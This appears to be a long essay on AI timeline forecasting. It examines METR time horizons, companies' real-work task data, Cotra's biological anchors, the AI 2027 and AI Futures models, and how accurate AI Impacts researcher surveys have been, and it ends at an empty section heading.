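METR has also tried measuring research by what it costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested this on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged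 from $0 to $3,300, and the best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and the results come from one competition in which people had already found most of the easy improvements.

### Do the trends hold for real work?

AI companies have recently published data on tasks that their own researchers give to agents. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and updated the figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon.

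In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about current abilities and future growth. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For comparison, he converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons, counting five points as one doubling of the horizon. The resulting benchmark horizons are 41 times longer than Google's real-work horizon and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

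A large gap isn't surprising. Naam notes that METR timed generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project might work up to ten times faster, and he acknowledges that *AI 2027* expects some difference. A constant 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would delay the dates by about 20 months at the four-month pace without changing the slope. His claim about slow growth matters more than the gap, because slow growth would lengthen the delay every year. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't help settle whether growth is slow.

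By OpenAI's own figures, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates can be converted into rough time horizons by assuming METR's logistic curve and treating every task as if its length were the geometric mean of its group's range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
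|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, growth on real work is only a little slower than on METR's tasks. At 80% it is very slow, as Naam says. The rates differ because success improved more on the longer tasks, which makes the October curve flatter, but this flattening could easily be noise. If the true slope was the same in both months, the figures imply doubling every three and a half months at any success rate. The 80% row is especially uncertain because it covers tasks far shorter than those in the two groups.

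The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests were too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam tried to correct for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and says his conclusions don't change much.

Measured success rates also depend on which tasks employees give the agents. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved. The rates understate progress if employees now hand over harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. A single real-work horizon also averages over very different types of task. Success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing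 the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review found disagreement about how to interpret the gap. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already conceded in April that METR's trend has flaws, but they still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They also cited real use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. That is good evidence that people find such agents useful, but revenue can grow quickly even if the agents only handle short tasks.

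If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work kept doubling every five months, it would reach 167 hours around May 2029, two years later than the projection from METR's tasks, which assumes a four-month doubling time. At 80% success, the same method gives about 2041. Neither date deserves much confidence, because both come from seven months of data. The 2029 date is 31 months ahead, so in Farmer and Lafond's formula the term for error in the estimated slope is 31²/7 = 137, more than four times the term for future surprises, which is 31.

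## How do forecasting models turn trends into a date?

To turn a trend into a date for AGI, a forecasting model needs a target for the trend to reach and assumptions about what will speed up or slow down progress before then. Two of the most influential approaches set the target very differently. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, mostly by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI will be able to do AI research, and its models account for AI speeding up its own development.

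### Cotra's biological anchors

By a transformative model, Cotra meant one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute the training would need, how much was available in 2020 and how quickly that amount would grow. If growth were constant, the rest would be simple arithmetic:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute available) / log(yearly growth factor)

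The compute needed was the hardest part to estimate, because nobody had trained such a model. In the main comparison, Cotra assumed that it would do about as much computation per second as a human brain, then estimated how much compute it would take to train a model of that size. That amount depends on how long the model must run before it gets feedback on whether it did something well. Feedback on completing a sentence can come within seconds, but a research project might take months to succeed or fail, so each piece of feedback uses far more compute. Cotra made separate estimates for feedback that takes seconds, weeks and years.

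Her most extreme comparison was with evolution. She estimated the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolutionary history, nearly all of it by nematode worms. She then took a weighted average of her estimates.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had used about 10²³ FLOP, which left a gap of roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Developers could close it by spending more money, buying cheaper computing power and finding better algorithms. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

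### Which of her inputs were wrong?

That date now looks late to most forecasters, including Cotra, who had moved to about 2040 by 2022. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, looks for the mistake using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox graded Tom Davidson's newer version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander thinks most of the criticisms apply to Cotra's version too. The table compares the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's figures, which are based on data from 2020 to 2025.

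| Growth each year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 22 | 12 |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and the last row assumes constant growth. Cotra expected growth in spending and hardware to level off eventually, which helps explain why her own date was later than 2042.

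Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for developers also training each model for longer. They made a bigger mistake about algorithms. Correcting only that input cuts the forecast wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only compute cuts it to 18.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a model that nobody has built. This adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the error in her estimate on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from the study. According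 to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also pointed out that a complicated forecast could depend on one or two inputs that were little more than guesses.

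### Was the rest of the model sound?

Alexander thinks it mostly was. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030, which is close to many current forecasts. But this agreement doesn't show that the model is sound, because a flawed model could produce the same date.

There is also some doubt that a single input was to blame. A reader on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that when Cotra shortened her own timelines, she listed about five changes, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress.

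The anchors are harder to defend. Alexander says the highest and lowest cancel out, so the result hardly changes if you keep only the most plausible one, a human brain learning from tasks that last hours to days. His critics reply that averaging helps when several estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing, but there is no reason to expect errors to cancel when some of the estimates are unrelated to the question. The total computation done by nematodes, for example, may be irrelevant to AI. I think the critics are right about the method, and Alexander allows that the result may have been good luck.

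Alexander and his critics also disagree about whether AI has changed in a way the model couldn't represent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander says this hasn't happened, and that reasoning models were too small a change to count. His critics say reasoning models do count, because they improved a lot without the hundredfold increases in training compute that separated earlier generations of GPT.

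Whoever is right, the model was too confident, because it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised it for using single values for important inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. With a range that included threefold yearly progress, the model would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

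### The time-horizon model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a model that started from METR's time horizon and left out biology. The model estimated when the time horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder, the group's term for an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers, but faster and more cheaply.

The scenario in *AI 2027* is faster than its authors' central forecast. Alexander, one of the authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing.

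The most controversial part of the model was the shape of the trend. The forecasters thought growth might be superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that an AI that can already do year-long projects may need few new skills to do two-year ones.

This assumption has a strange mathematical consequence. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. The length of task required for a superhuman coder then hardly matters:

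| Doublings required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 months | 29 months |
| 22 | 88 months | 36 months |

Ten extra doublings make the required task about a thousand times longer. This delays the forecast date by more than three years on the exponential trend, but by only seven months on the superexponential one.

A central objection from a critic who writes as titotal, made in June 2025, was that the curve reaches infinity within a few years wherever it starts, so the date depends mostly on the choice of curve and very little on METR's data. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the historical data badly, and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland had already released a revised model by then, which titotal thought fixed some of the problems but left most of them.

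*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that its authors never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they use other evidence too. It argues that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that vibes combined with a model are better than vibes alone. This is a fair defence of having a model, but it doesn't answer the objection that a curve chosen by judgement can make a guess look like a calculation.

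METR has measured faster growth since then, but a single speed-up, which many people attribute to reasoning models, is weak evidence that every future doubling will take less time than the last.

By August 2026, the authors had accepted much of this criticism. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Different views on superexponential growth can also lead to vastly different dates.

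### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the group replaced its model with one that simulates research inside a leading AI company. In the model, progress depends on how many experiments the company can run and how well it chooses them. The number of experiments depends on programming work and compute. Choosing them well takes research taste, the skill of guessing which ideas are worth testing.

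AI first helps with programming, until it could replace a company's programmers (the Automated Coder, or AC, milestone). Its research taste also improves, until it could replace the researchers too. Better research produces better training recipes, which raise effective compute and lead to more capable AI. That AI then does the next round of research.

The new model still depends on a judgment about how much effective compute AC requires. That judgment was at first based on METR's time horizons, so the new model inherited some of the old one's problems.

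The new model also predicted that full automation of coding would come about three to five years later than the old one did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the difference to lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding. That speedup turned out to be what the authors underestimated most.

### Four forecasts in a year

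| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |

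The November row is for a harder milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so the last change is larger than it looks.

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their doubling time for time horizons. Kokotajlo's went from 5.5 months to 4, which brings the date forward by 15 months over ten doublings. He also reduced the length of task that AC would need to complete 80% of the time, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change rests entirely on his judgement of one model, and on a four-month trend it brings the date forward by another six months.

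In August the authors added two ways to estimate when AC would arrive. One extends the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, extends coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. That requires log₂(19/1) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This is a much clearer calculation than the one based on time horizons, but the inputs are still uncertain:

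| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |

The required uplift makes little difference to the forecast date. The current uplift matters much more, even though people can measure it today. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downwards because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's employees, who Kokotajlo thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The people best placed to know the current uplift therefore disagree by enough to move the date by two and a half years.

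All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which the forecasters called a "somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, they changed their minds dramatically. The methods used different data, but the same people chose the inputs and used the same model to turn them into dates, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. The individual forecasts were also very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

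### How accurate was AI 2027?

The AI 2027 scenario contains many specific predictions, so people can compare it with events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review in autumn 2025, found that events were only about a month behind the scenario, but noted that the earliest predictions were the easiest to verify.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) were stricter in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared each measure's rate of progress with the scenario's and concluded that the quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data, their preliminary figure rose to about 75% by July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%.

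Part of the range comes from different ways of combining the results. The 65% figure comes from averaging over categories of prediction. When the authors averaged over individual predictions in February, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide.

In the scenario, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this advance would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and autumn 2028. The authors expected somewhat slower progress than this, before counting any help from AI, because growth in compute and staff would probably slow.

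An overall score can hide the measures that matter most. Second Thoughts objected that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall score of 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the prediction, which is evidence that customers find the systems useful. Naam sides with the sceptics in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because on OpenAI's internal tasks AI could handle only much shorter jobs than the scenario predicted.

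In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The estimated speedup had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it within a year. Some of that change is probably real, but when estimates can swing so far, neither the earlier one nor the new one deserves much confidence.

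### A forecast of under 4%

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI Futures converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. That figure fits if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74.

Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes more than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that doubling both doubles the speed of progress but doubling only one raises it by a factor of √2. Then a 1.7-fold speedup from extra labour alone would take 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much labour.

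Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, the August version of the AI Futures Model had put the chance of such an acceleration (at least 1.7 times) by November at under 4%. An event that unlikely can still happen by chance, but the forecast was less than three months old and concerned the model's central quantity, so the authors reasonably treated the result as a sign that something was wrong.

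The forecast may not have failed. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, the part due to AI is between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't narrow this range by checking the data.

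Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model's inputs and structure. One of their leading candidate mistakes concerns coding by systems close to the AC level. They also infer that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have added more to research speed than earlier points did. They call the analysis highly preliminary and draw no strong conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that the estimate of AI's contribution, 1.7 times, may be too high, because Anthropic probably sped up partly by having more compute for experiments. METR had found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but a company can give its researchers more chips for small tests without training larger models. If AI caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, its contribution would be about 1.3 times, and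 the August forecast would look much less bad.

### What the authors did with the surprise

They published five days after METR's report and didn't have time to rebuild the model, so they used several quick methods to estimate when SAR would arrive. They warned that there might be errors.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
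| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

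Most of these use information from or about Anthropic, so if that information is misleading, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. The authors say that self-reported uplift may be too high.

The February 2027 date is the least convincing. The forecasters kept their existing model and discarded every run in which acceleration by November didn't match METR's estimate. Even in Kokotajlo's version, acceleration of 1.7 times or more had a chance of under 4%, so only a small and unusual set of runs can have survived. In a typical surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's own tests, in which staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The surviving runs may therefore match METR's estimate for the wrong reason, which would make them a poor guide to what happens next.

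The surviving runs also tend to speed up suddenly. Adding a requirement that acceleration be 1.2 times in May moved the predicted date later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than usual for runs that reach 1.7 by November.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that many forecasters were updating because they had not taken the companies' own reports seriously earlier, and should have made much of this update months before. He also warns that when growth is exponential, small differences in how quickly it accelerates can move a forecast date by a lot. I find this more persuasive than treating METR's report as a sudden change in the world, because the acceleration it measured had been building for months, even though forecasters changed their views within a week.

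### Does automated research feed on itself?

The most important assumption in these models is that AI which speeds up research will produce better AI, which will speed up research even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson's simple model gives about the same answer if software improvements alone can keep the process going.

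Whether AI can keep speeding up its own progress depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The company's chips can then do twice as much research, but the next doubling takes more work because the AI has already found the easiest improvements.

| Extra work for each new doubling | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
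|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 1.9 months | 18 months |
| 2 times as much | 6 months | 30 months |
| 3 times as much | 30 months | 6.6 years |

If the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than research capacity, each doubling is quicker than the last and there is an explosion. If it grows faster, progress slows. Research is fully automated in both cases, so a company can reach SAR without an explosion.

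Bottlenecks can also prevent an explosion. If research in the top row depends equally on labour and experimental compute, as before, and the number of chips stays fixed, twice as much labour multiplies research by only 1.41. The next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, so it takes slightly longer than the one before. Five doublings then take 34 months instead of 18.

People who expect an explosion reply that better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers with better judgment about what to test also need fewer experiments to learn the same thing. And the loop doesn't have to continue indefinitely to matter. A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, defends the scenario in *AI 2027* as aggressive but plausible. In his reading of the argument, once superhuman coders exist, humans working without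 them would need a moderate number of years, perhaps five, to automate the rest of AI research. If the coders made research five times as fast, that work would take one year.

Some delays would also remain even with cleverer researchers. A better training recipe has no effect until someone trains a model with it. AI Futures added this delay to its model in August, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues' work on algorithms suggests another limit, because many of the largest past improvements helped mainly when developers also used more compute. If that is still true, AI can't substitute new ideas for new chips as easily as an intelligence explosion requires.

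I don't think anyone has measured these quantities well enough to say which row of the table is closest to reality, and a single estimate of 1.7 is not enough. An explosion and a one-off improvement can look identical at first, and we can tell them apart only by whether the next few doublings arrive faster or slower than the previous ones.

The dispute over feedback matters more for some forecasts than others. The straight-line projection of research taste reaches SAR in 2027 if the recent pace continues, even without further acceleration from automation, so a sceptic about feedback could accept that date. The group's forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 depends more on feedback, because it leaves very little time between automating AI research and matching top experts at virtually everything else.

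Tadepalli thinks people with long timelines disagree mostly about this second step. AI research may be unusually easy to automate because companies have plenty of data about it and can run experiments on a computer. To become a top expert in other fields, AI may need data that someone has to collect in the outside world, and faster AI research wouldn't necessarily speed that up. The AI Futures Model treats the step mostly as more AI research, and METR's report has no evidence about whether that is right.

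## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

The AI Futures models rely on the judgement of a few people, whereas the AI Impacts surveys collect the views of many machine-learning researchers. The first survey is now ten years old, so people can check some of its shorter-term answers.

### Who takes part

Katja Grace leads the surveys. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and in 2023 the team added four more. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about risk wouldn't affect whether they answered. The team also pays respondents.

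The numbers of respondents below are from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the HLMI and occupation dates are from Portfolio. The first two response rates and the 2016 date for occupations are from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
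| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

### How the answers become one date

Half the respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve showing how the probability rises over time.

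*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains the next two steps. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Both steps can distort what people said. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves, the combined result hardly changed.

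The averaging matters more, because it means the date of 2042 is not necessarily what a typical respondent believes. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by some year at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the published date would be that year or earlier, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and combined the HLMI and occupation questions into one estimate. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He isn't confident that the median is the better choice, but his result shows that the same answers can support a headline date of 2047 or 2073.

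Any single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In the same analysis, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### How much does the wording matter?

The gap between the HLMI and occupation dates was even wider in 2016, at 77 years. Alexander notes that Grace described the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing. Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the answer. The table gives the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting.

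| Milestone | Time until a 50% chance, when asked for a year | Chance within a fixed time, when asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
| All occupations automatable | 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

AI Impacts randomly assigned the wording each respondent saw, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs. Yet the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2043 in one group and 2063 in the other. That 20-year difference is slightly larger than the change in the published HLMI date between 2016 and 2024.

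The effect is common but doesn't appear on every question. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked ten narrower questions from the first survey. Asking for a probability produced later forecasts on five of them, the same forecast on three and earlier forecasts on two.

The survey's questions have stayed almost the same, so wording can't explain why the forecast HLMI date keeps getting earlier. This makes the survey better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when HLMI will arrive. However, some of the biggest drop, from 2059 to 2047, may reflect a change in who was surveyed, because AI Impacts widened the pool from two venues to six that year.

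All three revisions went in the same direction, which could mean that researchers are slow to take in new evidence. If they had already taken all the available evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

### The 2016 forecasts looked accurate at first

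No one can score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing Python code and winning at poker. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried.

Levermore checked these forecasts in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be done by then, and he judged that 10 had been. He was 90% confident that the number done was really between 7 and 15, because some of the tasks are hard to judge and companies may not announce everything they can do.

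His post gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.19 in one version and 0.21 in another, and his table of forecasts and outcomes yields 0.21. Both scores are better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. When he made every forecast either 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later, the score worsened to between 0.26 and 0.29, so the researchers seem to have been about right on the overall pace of progress.

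They were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 tasks to be done, but had no idea which ones, could have given each task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's method is slightly unfair to the experts because it rounds most of their probabilities down, but using his finer estimates would improve their score only to about 0.20.

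His own test of this point makes the researchers look better. He shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31, far worse than their real score. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27. Still, the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier. Four of the eight tasks they had given at least an even chance were done, compared with six of the other 24.

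Checking the forecasts again would test them much better, because the researchers gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by 2026.

### Why Alexander doubts that this was skill

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts until he compared them with the 2022 ones. In 2022, AI Impacts asked about the same tasks in the same words, including some that AI could already do. The table shows six of the tasks and the year in which Alexander judges that AI first did each one.

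| Task | Year achieved | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
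| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

In the first three rows, the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave future dates for tasks that had already been achieved. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task and so read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander considers this possibility and responds by pointing to five other tasks that nothing had yet achieved when the researchers answered. They expected these tasks to take between four and ten years, but according to his judges, ChatGPT achieved them when it came out about three months after the survey.

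He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so when he wrote.

His finding that nine tasks were done earlier than the 2022 researchers expected, and none later, is weaker evidence than it looks. He was writing in June 2023 and almost every median was 2025 or later, so almost any task already done had to count as early. A fairer test is to count the tasks done before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of being done. If the researchers were well calibrated, this would eventually happen for about three of the 32 tasks, but it had already happened for eight. Five of the nine achievements came from one product, so the mistakes weren't all separate, but the researchers' forecasts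 were still clearly too late.

Alexander suggests that respondents were choosing a reasonable-sounding number of years instead of a date. If people always say that a moderately hard task is about seven years away, and AI does it in 2023, the 2016 forecasts will look brilliant and the 2022 ones foolish. In the six years between the two surveys, the median forecast moved about three years later. That is halfway between the zero shift expected if respondents always named the same year and the six-year shift expected if they always named the same number of years away.

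This plausibly explains both results, and it means the researchers deserve less credit for their good score in 2016. But it doesn't show that they were merely guessing. They had much more evidence in 2022 than in 2016, and they moved their forecasts for three of the hardest tasks 14 to 29 years earlier.

### What can be scored from the newer surveys?

One of those three tasks was to prove new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The median forecast was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. If any of the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 are good enough, the first forecast was about 40 years too late and the second about 11. The first forecast looks better as a probability forecast, because the researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave the task a 10% chance by 2026. According to Levermore's summary, AI must also come up with the theorems, so proving a conjecture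 that people had already stated may not count.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave several AI milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. These included building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. AI agents can now finish some software tasks that take a person about a week, so they can probably build such a website already. If so, that counts in the forecast's favor, but it is not very informative, since someone who had given a 95% chance would score better.

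The December 2024 survey contains the most striking miss. Todd says one question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In October the company released 722 more manuscripts by the same model, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

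Whether the forecast has already failed depends on which of these results are correct, and mathematicians haven't had time to check most of them.

| Result | How far anyone has checked it |
|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Not formally validated by late October 2026; Todd says this could take several years |
| Manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check | A computer has checked each step of the logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem |
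| The other manuscripts | No formal check, and OpenAI says they could contain errors |

A Lean proof is strong evidence even when it comes from the company that made the claim, because anyone with the file can rerun the check. It isn't the same as acceptance by independent mathematicians, and the Navier–Stokes result doesn't yet have a Lean proof or that acceptance.

If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, the median forecast was 28 years too late. A 50% chance within 30 years, with the same chance every year, implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. That forecast would get a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. If the proof is wrong, the forecast would have failed only if one of the other problems is important enough to count.

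This question can't represent the whole survey, because it is one of many and people discuss it because its result was so surprising. The survey's respondents were also not unusual in expecting slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

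### How much weight should the surveys get?

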